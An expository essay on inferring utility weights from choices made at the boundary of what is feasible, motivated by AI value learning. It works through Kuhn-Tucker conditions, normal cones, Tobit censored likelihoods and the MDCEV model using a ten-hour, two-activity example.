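# Inferring preferences from choices made at the limit of what is feasible

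## What a choice reveals inside the feasible set and at its boundary

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, usually so that an AI system can act on the result. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its most far-reaching version, in which a system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Such a system might achieve people's goals better than they can, whereas one that copies their behaviour can at best match them.

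The underlying statistical problem is older than the interest in AI. Economists estimate utility functions from purchases, and operations researchers work on inverse optimisation, which starts from decisions and looks for an objective, or for constraints, that would make those decisions exactly or nearly optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews this second field. Typically the researcher writes down a utility function with a few unknown parameters and asks which values would have led the person to choose as they did.

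Preferences are harder to infer when a person has gone as far as they could. Someone who spends every available hour on one activity wanted at least that much of it, but we can't tell how much more they would have taken. Choices at a limit are common. *Microeconometric Models of Consumer Demand* (Dubé, 2018) examined the 2012 purchases of 52,093 American households over 6.57 million shopping trips. The average product category contained 64.4 brands, and a household that bought anything in a category bought 1.07 brands on average. Households therefore chose the lowest possible quantity, zero, for nearly every brand on nearly every trip.

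### Ten hours and two activities

Take a person who divides ten hours between activities A and B, with utility

U = θ ln(1+A) + ln(1+B)

where A and B stand for the hours spent on each. The logarithms mean that each further hour of an activity adds less than the hour before. The parameter θ, a positive number, is the weight of A relative to B. The weight on B can stay fixed at 1 because doubling both weights would change no decision, so choices carry information only about their ratio.

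The feasible set consists of all the options the person could have taken, which here are all pairs of non-negative hours that add up to ten or less. On a graph with A along the bottom and B up the side, it is a triangle. Both activities add to utility, so the person uses all ten hours and chooses a point on the slanted edge A + B = 10.

At an interior choice, a small move in every relevant direction was still possible. In this example, the relevant moves swap time between A and B. At a boundary choice, at least one limit stops further movement, and a corner is a boundary choice with some quantity at its minimum or maximum. The whole slanted edge is part of the triangle's boundary. To treat points along this edge as interior, mathematicians use the relative interior, which *Lecture notes convex nonlinear optimization* defines as the interior measured within the smallest flat space containing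 the set. Within the line A + B = 10, every point with some time for both activities is interior, and only the two ends are corners.

One more hour of A adds utility at the rate θ/(1+A), and one more hour of B at the rate 1/(1+B), which equals 1/(11−A) when the day is full. If the person does some of both, the rates must be equal, since otherwise they would gain by moving time from one activity to the other. Equal rates give

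θ = (A+1)/(11−A)

and a single observed choice then fixes θ. At a corner the argument works in one direction only. A person who spends all ten hours on A gains at the rate θ/11 from the last of them and could have gained at the rate 1 from starting on B. They stay put if θ/11 is at least 1. Any θ from 11 upwards produces the same day.

| Hours on A | Hours on B | What follows for θ |
|---|---|---|
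| 0 | 10 | at most 1/11 |
| 3 | 7 | exactly 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | exactly 1 |
| 9 | 1 | exactly 5 |
| 10 | 0 | at least 11 |

The scale is also very uneven near its end. Between nine and ten hours of A, θ rises from 5 to 11, and every value above 11 gives the same choice, ten hours.

### The Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The same reasoning works for any number of quantities and limits. Kuhn and Tucker published the general conditions in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951. Farina (2024) notes in *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* that William Karush had reached them more than ten years earlier in an unpublished master's thesis, which is why many authors call them the KKT conditions.

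Suppose a person picks a list of quantities x to make U(x) as large as possible, subject to limits gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ. Write ∇U for the gradient, the list of rates at which utility rises with each quantity; as an arrow it points in the direction of fastest improvement. At the best choice x* there is a number μⱼ for each limit, its multiplier, such that:

- gⱼ(x*) ≤ bⱼ for every j. The choice respects all the limits.
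- ∇U(x*) = Σ μⱼ ∇gⱼ(x*). Any direction in which utility would still rise runs into a limit, so no feasible small move brings an improvement.
- μⱼ ≥ 0 for every j. Loosening a limit never makes the person worse off.
- μⱼ (bⱼ − gⱼ(x*)) = 0 for every j. A limit with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

A limit that must hold exactly enters the same sum, with a multiplier of either sign.

The multiplier is the rate at which utility rises, per unit, as a constraint is loosened slightly. Kuhn and Tucker interpret multipliers as prices. In a production problem, each one is the value of a scarce input, measured in units of the output. A constraint binds if the person would have chosen differently without it. Many texts, including Farina's notes, use "binding" for any constraint that holds with equality, even though such a constraint may not affect the choice. For example, a person with θ exactly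 11 spends ten hours on A and none on B, so the limit B ≥ 0 holds with equality. Removing that limit would not change the choice, and its multiplier is zero.

In the ten-hour example, let λ be the multiplier on the total, and μ_A and μ_B the multipliers on the requirements that A and B not be negative. The second condition becomes two equations:

θ/(1+A) = λ − μ_A

1/(1+B) = λ − μ_B

At an interior choice μ_A and μ_B are zero, which leaves two equations for the two unknowns θ and λ. With five hours on each activity, θ is 1 and λ is 1/6. (A full eleventh hour would add about 0.16, slightly less than 1/6, because the gains shrink as hours are added.) At A = 10 there are still two equations but three unknowns, since μ_B may now be positive. The equations reduce to θ = 11(1 + μ_B), so the observer's remaining uncertainty about θ is entirely uncertainty about μ_B, which no record of the person's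 hours contains.

Dubé derives the same split for shoppers. For each product a shopper buys, the value of a little more of it, measured against money spent elsewhere, equals its price. For each product the shopper doesn't buy, that value is at most the price, so a non-purchase yields only an inequality.

The conditions can fail at an optimum if the feasible set has a sharp enough point. Kuhn and Tucker's example is the region under the curve y = (1−x)³ with x and y non-negative, where the person wants x as large as possible. The best point is (1, 0), but no multipliers satisfy the conditions there because the curve is parallel to the line y = 0 where they meet. Farina shows that this never happens when the limits are linear. Kuhn and Tucker also prove that the conditions guarantee an optimum when the objective is concave (each further unit adds no more than the last) and the limits are suitably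 well behaved. The ten-hour problem meets both requirements, so the values of θ consistent with A = 10 are exactly those that are at least 11.

### The normal cone

These conditions can also be stated geometrically, in a form that extends to problems where solving for each multiplier would be tedious. The normal cone at a point x* is the set of directions d that make a right or obtuse angle with every feasible move away from x*, so that d·(y − x*) ≤ 0 for every feasible y. Utility may rise fastest in any of these directions while x* remains the best feasible choice. For linear limits, the Kuhn-Tucker conditions require that ∇U(x*) lie in the normal cone. For curved limits, the cone comes from their linear approximations at x*.

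In the earlier triangle, with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the point (5, 5) is halfway along the slanted edge. The only direction there that makes no acute angle with any move into the triangle points straight out, up and to the right at 45 degrees, so the normal cone is that single ray. The utility gradient at (5, 5) is (θ/6, 1/6), which lies on the ray only if θ = 1.

At the corner (10, 0), where the slanted edge meets the bottom of the triangle, the cone is a wedge that runs from the 45-degree arrow, through the arrow pointing right, to the arrow pointing straight down. The gradient there is (θ/11, 1). At θ = 11 it lies on the upper edge of the wedge, and as θ grows it turns towards the horizontal but stays inside the wedge. When θ is below 11, the gradient is steeper and falls outside the wedge, so the person would rather move up the slanted edge and spend some time on B.

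The width of the cone therefore measures how much a choice leaves undetermined. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) works out the consequences for linear problems with n quantities, where the objectives that make a corner optimal fill a cone of full dimension n. For more general objectives, it gives a condition under which a single choice with a one-ray normal cone fixes the parameters up to scale. The condition fails whenever there are more parameters than quantities. The ten-hour example, with two weights and two quantities, just meets it. When one choice with a one-ray cone doesn't fix the parameters, pooling several can. The condition never applies to corners when there are two or more quantities, because a corner's normal cone then has more than one ray.

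### Strong preference, tight limits and error

So far the only explanation for ten hours of A has been a strong preference for A. Two others leave the same record.

A person with T hours instead of ten spends all of them on A whenever θ is at least 1 + T. Someone with θ = 4 gives the whole of a two-hour evening to A, mostly because time is short. On a ten-hour day, they would spend 8.6 hours on A and the rest on B. A limit can also apply to only one activity. If the place where the person does A closes after four hours, a day with four hours of A and six of B shows only that θ is at least 5/7. An observer who doesn't know about the closing time would treat the choice as interior and conclude that θ equals 5/7, even if the person has θ = 3 and would have stayed for eight hours.

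*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives a small example of the same loss. An agent chooses randomly between two actions, favouring the one with the higher reward, and a rule caps the probability of the second action at 75 per cent. The second action is worth 2 more than the first, so without the cap the agent would choose it about 88 per cent of the time. With the cap, the agent chooses it 75 per cent of the time, and an observer who ignored the cap would infer a reward difference of about 1.1. An observer who knows about the cap can correctly conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

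The remaining explanation is error, which undermines the inequality itself. A person with θ = 9 does best with 9.8 hours of A. Rounding up to ten lowers their utility by only 0.017 units, a loss few people would notice, but it leads the observer to conclude that θ is at least 11. The mistake may also be the observer's, for instance if a diary records only whole hours. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author argues that a system needs a good model of human mistakes to do better than the people it learns from. At a corner, the observer needs such a model even to infer one number from one choice.

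Observing the same person with a different feasible set can separate some of these cases. If they still spend all of a twenty-hour stretch on A, then θ must be at least 21, assuming no error. If they switch to B partway through, the choice is interior and determines θ. Slips and rounding show up as scatter when the same choice is repeated. Both methods require more data than a single day's choice at the limit.

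### Likelihoods and the problem of exact repeats

Real people vary from day to day, so even interior choices rarely all give the same θ. If someone spends three hours on A on Monday and five on Tuesday, the formula gives θ = 0.5 for Monday and θ = 1 for Tuesday. To combine them, statisticians use a likelihood, which is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of the observed choices as a function of the unknown parameters. The usual estimate is the parameter values that make the likelihood largest. If ln θ varies from day to day in a bell curve of known width around some centre, the likelihood is largest when the centre is the average of ln 0.5 and ln 1, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.71.

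A density assigns probability to ranges. The probability that someone spends between three and four hours on A is the area under the curve from three to four, so the probability of any single point is zero. This causes no problem for interior choices, because we don't expect two people to both spend exactly 3.27 hours on A.

At a corner, people with different preferences make the same choice. Suppose the values of ln θ among a thousand people follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 115 of them have θ of 11 or more, and all of these people spend exactly ten hours on A. About as many have θ of 1/11 or less and spend exactly none. A continuous density for hours assigns zero probability to exactly ten hours and to exactly none, so a model that uses one rules out about 230 of the thousand observations before any fitting starts.

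Fitting a density anyway causes problems that depend on its shape. A bell curve over hours puts some of its area below zero and above ten, where no choice can fall. A more flexible curve can grow a spike at ten, and narrowing the spike raises the likelihood without limit while adding no information about θ. Dropping the people at the corners doesn't help either, because it removes those with the strongest preferences. Dubé similarly objects that discarding zero purchases leaves a biased sample.

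The corner needs its own probability, which is the chance that θ is 11 or more, about 11.5 per cent in this population. Censored estimation obtains it by treating the recorded ten hours as a lower bound on the hours the person wanted, and mixed likelihoods derive it from the Kuhn-Tucker inequalities.

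## Censored likelihoods: the boundary choice as a clipped wish

Censored estimation begins with a desired quantity that may lie outside the feasible set. The data record that quantity if it is feasible and the limit if it is not. James Tobin introduced this idea to economics in 1958 to explain household spending on durable goods, and *Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982) surveys the literature that followed. Tobin had data on 735 households, some of which had spent nothing on durables. He related the share of income spent on durables to the age of the household's head and its liquid assets. Economists now call such models Tobit models because they resemble the older probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

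Amemiya interprets the desired quantity as what the household would choose to maximise its utility if it could ignore the boundary. He writes this quantity as a linear function of income plus an error term for everything about the household's preferences that the researcher doesn't observe.

### The likelihood and its three kinds of term

In the ten-hour example, let A* be the hours of A that the person wants in a given week. Suppose that A* = m + e, where m is the mean of the desired hours and e is a normal (bell-curve) error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person then does the following:

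- A = 0 if A* is zero or less
- A = A* if A* lies between zero and ten
- A = 10 if A* is ten or more

Tobin's model had only a lower limit. Rosett and Nelson added an upper limit in 1975, and Amemiya mentions an application to the health insurance of people on Medicare, where both a minimum coverage and a maximum amount apply.

Write φ for the density of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one, and Φ(z) for the probability that such a variable is below z. Each week then contributes one of three terms to the likelihood:

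| Hours on A | Term in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0 | Φ((0 − m)/σ) |
| between 0 and 10 | (1/σ) φ((A − m)/σ) |
| 10 | 1 − Φ((10 − m)/σ) |

The first and last terms are probabilities, and the middle one is a density. If the errors are independent from week to week, the likelihood is the product of the weekly terms. When there are many people, m usually depends on their observed characteristics, as it did for Tobin's households.

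### Three weeks of A

Suppose the person has ten free hours in each of three weeks and spends 10, 10 and 5 of them on A. Fix σ at 3 hours, so that only m is unknown. The logarithm of the likelihood is

2 ln[1 − Φ((10 − m)/3)] − (5 − m)²/18 + a constant

The first part comes from the two tens and rises with m, while the second comes from the week of five hours and is largest at m = 5. At the best m the two slopes cancel, which gives

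m = 5 + 6 h((10 − m)/3), where h(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

We can solve this by trial. At m = 9.9, h is evaluated at 0.033, where φ is 0.399 and 1 − Φ is 0.487. Their ratio is 0.819, so the right-hand side is 9.92, slightly above 9.9. At m = 9.91, the right-hand side is 9.90, slightly below 9.91. The solution is about 9.9 hours. Amemiya cites a proof by Olsen that the Tobit likelihood has a single peak, so a numerical search can't get stuck at a lower one.

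The two simpler ways of handling the tens give much lower estimates. The last column gives the θ that would produce each mean as an interior choice, using θ = (A+1)/(11−A).

| Treatment of the two tens | Estimated mean of desired hours | θ at that mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 | 1 |
| Take them as exact: (10 + 10 + 5)/3 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Treat them as lower bounds | 9.9 | about 10 |

The estimate of 9.9 hours has a standard error of about 2 hours. The standard error would have been 1.7 hours if the person had been able to act on all three wishes, so a week at the limit provides about 64 per cent as much information as an interior week.

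The estimate also depends heavily on σ. It is 8.6 hours with σ = 1 and 12.1 with σ = 6. As σ shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches 8.3, the figure we get by treating the tens as exact, because a wish far past the limit becomes very unlikely compared with one just at it. Researchers normally estimate σ along with m, mostly from the spread of the interior choices. There is only one interior choice here, and if we leave σ free, the likelihood peaks at a σ of about 6 and a mean of about 12.

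### Why the simpler treatments are biased

The methods give different estimates from the three weeks, but we can't tell from those weeks which method is right. Suppose instead that the person's desired hours have a true mean of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 3, and that we observe thousands of weeks. The interior weeks will average 7.6 hours. All weeks together will average 8.8, because every wish above ten is recorded as ten. More data won't move either average towards 9.9.

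The same errors distort estimates of what drives the choice. Amemiya shows that if a researcher fits an ordinary least-squares line only to households that bought something, the average error is not zero and varies with the households' characteristics, so the regression wrongly attributes part of the error to those characteristics. Goldberger found that all the slopes shrink towards zero in the same proportion if the characteristics are normally distributed. Under the same assumption, Greene found that a regression that keeps the zeros as exact values gives slopes equal to the true slopes multiplied by the share of non-zero observations, so if half the households buy nothing, the estimated slopes are half their true size. Neither result is guaranteed if the characteristics are not normally distributed. In a counterexample from Goldberger that includes only the buyers, two slopes that should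 both equal 1 are estimated at 1.11 and 0.89.

Dropping the tens also makes the data look like a truncated sample, which needs a different likelihood. A censored sample records values beyond a limit as the limit itself, whereas a truncated sample omits them, and the researcher doesn't know how many there were. The textbook chapter *Censored and truncated models* gives the example of a holiday spending survey conducted at an airport, where everyone is travelling and no one's spending is zero. To allow for the missing cases, the truncated likelihood divides each interior density by the probability of an interior choice, here Φ((10 − m)/σ) − Φ((0 − m)/σ).

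With σ = 3, a single week of eight hours gives a truncated estimate of 11.2, because the method allows for unobserved weeks above ten. A single week of five hours gives 5, because five is halfway between the limits and the corrections for the two sides cancel. Amemiya points out that the Tobit likelihood is the truncated likelihood multiplied by the probability of the observed pattern of interior and limit cases. An observer who has data on the ten-hour weeks but uses the truncated likelihood discards that second factor, which in the three-week example contains most of the evidence that the person wants a lot of A.

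### Several activities

With more than two activities, clipping each one separately isn't enough, because the hours still have to add up to ten. Wales and Woodland proposed a solution in 1983, which they called the Amemiya-Tobin approach. It starts from the shares that maximise a utility function with no random part and adds normal errors to them. Dong, Kaiser and Myrland (2003) say in *Estimation of Censored LA/AIDS Model with Endogenous Unit Values* that these errors may represent consumer mistakes, measurement errors, and random disturbances to the decision. The resulting latent shares add up to one, but some may be negative. The approach then sets the negative shares to zero and divides the others by their sum.

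Suppose the latent shares of activities A, B and C are 80, 40 and −20 per cent. The rule turns them into 66.7, 33.3 and 0, or 6.7 hours of A and 3.3 of B. Any latent shares in which A's is twice B's and C's is zero or less give the same hours. These shares form a line, and the likelihood of the observed choice is an integral of the normal density along it, weighted for the rescaling. Each further activity at zero adds a dimension to the integral. Dong and colleagues, who studied Norwegian households' purchases of six kinds of fish and three kinds of meat, had to approximate these integrals by simulation. With only two activities, the rule is again the two-limit Tobit model, so latent shares of 120 and −20 per cent become 100 and 0.

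Bhat, in *The Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value (MDCEV) Model*, objects that this account of behaviour does not allow for corners. The normal errors put some density outside the feasible set, and the researcher moves it to the boundary by what Bhat calls "ad hoc statistical procedures". The rule for moving it does not depend on whether the person would want to be at the corner.

The ten-hour example shows how the rule's answer can differ from the utility-maximising choice. Add a third activity C, and let the weights on ln(1+A), ln(1+B) and ln(1+C) be 11.85, 1.05 and 0.1. If hours could be negative, the person would choose 10.85 hours of A, 0.05 of B and −0.9 of C. The rule sets C to zero and scales down the rest, which leaves just under three minutes for B. But a person who maximises utility over the feasible set would do no B at all, because the marginal utility of A at ten hours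 is 11.85/11, or about 1.08, while that of B at zero hours is only 1.05. The difference in hours is tiny here, but it matters because the likelihood treats zero hours of B differently from a positive amount.

With two activities, this can't happen as long as each further hour adds less utility than the one before. The best feasible choice is then the desired quantity clipped at the nearest limit. For larger problems, Bhat prefers to make utility itself random and derive the corner from the Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Dong and colleagues defend the older approach on practical grounds. The probabilities of its purchase patterns always add to one, which the Kuhn-Tucker approach doesn't guarantee. It also works with popular demand systems whose utility functions are too awkward for the Kuhn-Tucker approach.

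### Errors, limits and wishes beyond the limit

Ordinary regression usually converges on the right slopes as data accumulate, even if the errors aren't normal or vary more for some people than for others. Tobit estimates may not, because each ten enters the likelihood as the area under the bell curve above ten, and there are no observations above ten to check the curve's shape against.

Estimates can be far off when the variance is not constant. Amemiya reports a calculation by Hurd for the truncated version of the model, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the observations and 1 for the rest. The true mean was −1, but with unlimited data the estimate converged on −121. Goldberger, also working with truncated samples, found large biases when the true errors followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. Arabmazar and Schmidt found that the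 bias grew when the variance was also unknown. Dependence between weeks is less harmful, and Robinson proved that Tobit estimates still converge on the true values when errors are correlated over time, provided the errors are normal with constant variance.

Nelson proposed a partial check, which compares the actual share of interior choices with the share the fitted curve implies. In the three-week example, the fitted curve implies that 49 per cent of weeks are at the ten-hour limit, and two of the three actually are, but three weeks are far too few for a test. Amemiya prefers to compare the Tobit estimates with Powell's, which rely on medians. Clipping the top of a distribution doesn't change its median as long as the median is below the limit. Here the median week is at the limit, so it shows only that the median wish is at least ten hours.

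A Tobit model also uses a single desired quantity to determine both whether someone does an activity and how much of it they do, though these decisions may have different causes. Amemiya describes a study of American foreign aid by Dudley and Montmarquette that instead uses one equation for whether a country receives aid and another for the amount, with no correlation between their errors. He finds that independence unrealistic too. Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, had already compared several models for quantities that are often exactly zero, along with ways of choosing between them.

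The analyst must know the limits. They may differ from one observation to the next, but Amemiya notes that a model with varying, unknown limits generally can't be estimated. Suppose that in the third week the place where the person does A closed after five hours. The five, like the tens, is then only a lower bound on the hours the person wanted. Every term in the likelihood now rises with m, so m no longer has a finite estimate, whereas before it was 9.9 hours.

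Even with known limits and normal errors, it is often unclear what a wish beyond the limit would be. EViews' *Censored Regression Models* gives the example of surveys that protect confidentiality by reporting all incomes above some level as that level. The higher incomes exist and could be looked up in the original records. Nobody, however, buys a negative amount of a durable good, and according to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the current literature treats Tobin's own application as a corner solution. In *A Dual Approach to Modeling Corner Solutions in Recreation Demand*, Phaneuf (1999) allows the desired number of trips to a fishing site to be negative, but calls these quantities economically meaningless except as latent variables that help to explain the observed trips.

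In the ten-hour example, a person who could spend negative time on B but still had ten hours in total would choose (11θ − 1)/(1 + θ) hours of A. This approaches 11 as θ grows but never reaches it, because ln(1+B) is undefined once B falls to −1. But a normal curve with mean 9.9 and standard deviation 3 has more than a third of its area above 11 hours, so more than a third of the fitted wishes correspond to no value of θ. We also can't use the wishes to predict what people would do with more time. A person with θ = 11 has a desired quantity of exactly ten hours by this formula, but would spend 19.2 hours on A if they had twenty.

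Tobit estimation suits cases where the limit comes from the way the answer was collected. Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance*, asked about 12,000 people in Japan for the highest tax rate they would accept in two hypothetical situations. Respondents had to pick a whole number from 1 to 50 per cent. The minimum was the choice of 31 per cent of respondents when the tax would reduce future taxes, and of 24 per cent when it would go directly to people with much lower incomes. Someone who would accept no tax increase had to answer 1, so it is clear what lies below the limit, and the researchers know both limits because they set them.

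The two-limit model is a natural choice here, though it relies on a normal curve for the missing part of the scale. Yamamura and Ohtake therefore also estimated effects at the median and at the 75th and 90th percentiles, which they could do without assuming normal errors. They couldn't estimate effects at the 25th percentile or below because too many answers were at the minimum.

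## Mixed likelihoods derived from utility maximisation

A Tobit model treats the hours a person wants as random, then clips them at the limit. The Kuhn-Tucker approach makes the utility function random instead. Each person chooses the best feasible option, and choices differ because people weigh the activities differently, for reasons the analyst doesn't observe. According to Bhat, Hanemann took this approach in his 1978 dissertation, before Wales and Woodland presented it in 1983 as an alternative to clipping shares.

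The resulting mixed likelihood gives interior choices a density and boundary choices a positive probability. A ten-hour week, which is at the limit, contributes the probability that θ is at least 11. This does not require assuming any desired hours above the limit.

### From optimality conditions to probabilities

Suppose a person divides ten hours among several activities, and xₖ hours of activity k add wₖ ln(1+xₖ) to utility. The analyst splits the logarithm of each weight into two parts, ln wₖ = vₖ + εₖ. Here vₖ is the typical value, which the analyst wants to estimate, and εₖ is an error that the person knows and the analyst doesn't. Pick any activity the person actually does and call it activity 1. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions compare every other activity with it:

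- If xₖ is positive, a little more time on either activity adds the same utility, so εₖ − ε₁ = gₖ.
- If xₖ is zero, starting on activity k would add no more than continuing with activity 1, so εₖ − ε₁ ≤ gₖ.

The number gₖ is (v₁ − ln(1+x₁)) − (vₖ − ln(1+xₖ)), which the analyst can compute from the recorded hours for any trial values of v. Because the errors are random, an equality contributes the density of the error difference at gₖ to the likelihood, and an inequality contributes the probability that the difference is below gₖ. These terms can't simply be multiplied together when the differences are correlated, so Dubé writes the general likelihood as the joint density of all the error differences, evaluated at gₖ for the goods a shopper buys and integrated up to gₖ for the rest.

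The density is defined over the errors, but the data are hours, so the density must also be multiplied by a Jacobian, which measures how fast the error differences change as the hours change. With two activities, an interior choice implies ln θ = ln(1+A) − ln(11−A). The slope of this expression is 12/((1+A)(11−A)), which is 1/3 at five hours and 0.6 at nine. People who choose about nine hours therefore cover a wider range of preferences than people who choose about five. With more activities, the Jacobian is the determinant of a matrix of such slopes.

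Omitting the Jacobian seriously distorts the estimates if the analyst also has to estimate how quickly people tire of an activity. If people hardly tire at all, small differences in weight produce large differences in hours, so every interior choice implies nearly the same weights. The errors could then all lie at the peak of their density, and the model would appear to fit very well whatever the data. Including the Jacobian removes this false advantage because it shrinks towards zero as the rate of tiring does.

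### The ten-hour likelihood

Let ln θ vary from week to week according to a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails. Give it a scale of 1 and centre it so that the median of θ is m. The probability that θ is below any positive number t is then t/(t+m), and the three parts of the likelihood follow:

- The person does no A if θ is at most 1/11, which has probability 1/(1+11m).
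- The person spends all ten hours on A if θ is at least 11, which has probability m/(m+11).
- In between, the density of θ is m/(θ+m)². Substituting θ = (A+1)/(11−A) and multiplying by the slope of θ with respect to A, which is 12/(11−A)², gives the density of A as 12m/(m(11−A)+A+1)².

If m is 1, the two probabilities are 1/12 each and the density is 1/12 everywhere between the ends. Over ten hours the density integrates to 10/12, so the total probability is 1.

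The likelihood of several weeks multiplies probabilities by densities, and the densities depend on the unit of time. Measuring in minutes instead of hours would divide each interior density by 60 for every value of m, so the best m would stay the same.

Now return to the three weeks in which the person spent 10, 10 and 5 hours on A. The logarithm of the mixed likelihood is

3 ln m − 2 ln(m+11) − 2 ln(m+1) + a constant

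Setting its slope to zero gives m² − 12m − 33 = 0, so m = 6 + √69, or about 14.3.

| Treatment of the two tens | Contribution of each ten | Estimate of m | Fitted share of weeks with ten hours of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | none | 1 | 8% |
| Treat them as interior | 12m/(m+11)² | 5.4 | 33% |
| Treat them as corners | m/(m+11) | 14.3 | 57% |

Every row of the last column uses the formula m/(m+11). The interior treatment wrongly assumes that θ was exactly 11 in both weeks. Its contribution peaks at m = 11 and then falls, so the tens count as evidence against any stronger taste for A. The corner probability keeps rising with m, and only the five-hour week keeps the estimate finite.

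Unlike the fitted wishes in the Tobit model, this estimate can predict behaviour under a different limit. With twenty hours and θ = 14.3, the person would spend 19.6 hours on A. In about 40 per cent of weeks, θ would be above 21 and they would still spend all their time on A. These predictions depend on the logistic curve and its assumed scale as much as on the data.

With only three weeks of data, the estimate of m is very uncertain. The range within one standard error, calculated for ln m, is about 4 to 51. The approach also attributes all variation to preferences, so rounding matters as much here as it did for a single choice. If the two 10-hour entries in the diary were really 9.8 hours, the estimate of m would be 4.6 instead of 14.3.

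### Many corners and the integral

With two activities, each corner probability is the area under a single curve. With more than two, the errors of all the activities at zero must satisfy their inequalities jointly, so the dimension of the integral grows with the number of zeros, as in the Amemiya-Tobin approach. Wales and Woodland assumed normal errors, for which these integrals have no simple formula, and this limited early applications to three or four goods.

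In a 2002 study, Kim, Allenby and Rossi kept the normal errors and approximated the integrals by simulation. They used the GHK simulator, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, which handles the inequalities one at a time. It calculates the probability that the first error satisfies its inequality, then draws a value for that error from the part of the bell curve where the inequality holds. Given that value, it does the same for the second error, and so on. The product of the probabilities is one estimate of the integral, and the average over many rounds is much more precise. Dubé mentions that they applied the model to shoppers' choices among yogurt flavours.

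Bhat considers this unnecessarily complicated and avoids the integral by changing the distribution. His model is called the multiple discrete-continuous extreme value (MDCEV) model. "Multiple discrete" means that people may choose several options at once, and "continuous" refers to how much of each they choose. The errors follow an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent errors of this kind with the same scale is logistic, so the ten-hour likelihood above is the MDCEV model for two activities. The example also shows what the general formula does at a corner.

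### Bhat's utility function and likelihood

Bhat's utility function, summed over all options k, is

U = Σ (γₖ/αₖ) ψₖ [(xₖ/γₖ + 1)^αₖ − 1]

The roles of its parameters are easier to see in the marginal utility, which is the rate at which utility rises with xₖ:

ψₖ (xₖ/γₖ + 1)^(αₖ − 1)

- ψₖ is the marginal utility at zero. It must be positive, and a higher value makes it less likely that the person skips option k.
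- γₖ, also positive, stretches the quantity scale. With a higher γₖ, the person tires of option k more slowly.
- αₖ, which can't exceed 1, controls how steeply marginal utility falls. At 1 it stays constant, and at large negative values the person has had enough almost at once.

As αₖ approaches zero, option k's contribution to utility becomes γₖψₖ ln(xₖ/γₖ + 1). Setting γₖ = 1 for both activities gives the utility function of the ten-hour example, where θ is the ratio of the two ψ values.

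Corners are possible because γₖ is above zero, which keeps the marginal utility of each activity finite at zero hours. If utility were instead θ ln A + ln B, the marginal utility of each activity would grow without limit as its hours approached zero, and the person would spend 10θ/(1+θ) hours on A. That is always more than zero and less than ten, however strong the preference, so the model would rule out even one week with all ten hours spent on A.

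For the likelihood, let Vₖ = ln ψₖ + (αₖ − 1) ln(xₖ/γₖ + 1), where ψₖ now stands for its typical value. Vₖ is the logarithm of the marginal utility at the observed quantity, without the error. If a person chooses M of the options, all options cost the same per unit and the errors have scale 1, the likelihood is

(M − 1)! × J × (the product of e^Vₖ over the chosen options) / (the sum of e^Vₖ over all options)^M

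The Jacobian J is the product of the cₖ multiplied by the sum of their inverses, where cₖ = (1 − αₖ)/(xₖ + γₖ) for each chosen option k. For five hours each of A and B, both values of c are 1/6, so J is 1/36 × 12 = 1/3, the slope found earlier.

The formula has no remaining integral, however many options are at zero. The probability that all ten hours go to A falls as alternatives are added. It is m/(m+11) when B is the only other activity, and m/(m+22) when there is also a third activity with the same typical weight as B, because A then has to beat two alternatives.

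When a person chooses only one option, M and the factor J both equal 1, and the likelihood reduces to e^V for the chosen option divided by the sum of e^V over all options. If αₖ is 1 for every option, nobody tires of anything, so each person puts everything into the best option. The model is then the multinomial logit, the standard model for choosing one option from a list. Analysts had previously extended such models to several choices by listing every combination as a separate option. Ten activities give 1,023 combinations, and Bhat adds that including the quantities as well is cumbersome.

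Many environmental economists take a different shortcut and omit the error from one option, usually the option of spending on everything outside the study. Bhat objects that the results then depend on which option has no error, as the ten-hour example shows. Suppose the typical weights on A and B are equal and only A has an extreme value error. The probability of ten hours of A is then 8.7 per cent, and that of ten hours of B is about 0.002 per cent. If only B has the error, the two probabilities are swapped. If both activities have errors, the probabilities are equal, as symmetry requires, at 1/12 each.

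Vásquez Lavín and Hanemann (2008), in *Functional Forms in Discrete/Continuous Choice Models With General Corner Solution*, accept the arbitrariness because it keeps the likelihood simple when the utility function is more complicated than Bhat's. Judging by the numbers above, the arbitrariness can be a serious drawback when most of the evidence comes from the corners.

### Parameters that are hard to separate

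The conclusion that ten hours of A require a θ of at least 11 depends on how quickly the person tires of A. If γ for A is 10 instead of 1, the marginal utility of A falls by only half over ten hours, and any θ of at least 2 produces the same week. A long stretch of one activity may reflect a strong initial attraction or slow satiation.

The two satiation parameters are also hard to estimate separately. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, marginal utility falls to 41 per cent of its starting value after five hours and to 30 per cent after ten. With γ = 4.3 and α close to zero, it falls to 46 and 30 per cent. Bhat recommends estimating each parameter with the other fixed and keeping the version that fits better. When he tried to estimate both together for the vehicles owned by 3,500 households in the San Francisco Bay Area, the estimation failed.

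Another pair can't be separated even with unlimited data if all options cost the same. Suppose both activities in the ten-hour example have γ = 1 and the same α. An interior choice then satisfies

ln θ = (1 − α) ln((1+A)/(11−A))

If we double 1 − α, ln m and the scale of the errors together, the predicted hours don't change, even for a twenty-hour day. Our estimate of 14.3 assumed α close to zero and an error scale of 1. With α = 0.5 and an error scale of 0.5, the same three weeks give a median θ of 3.8 and identical predictions. An observer who wants to know how strongly the person prefers A therefore has to determine the curvature, α, first.

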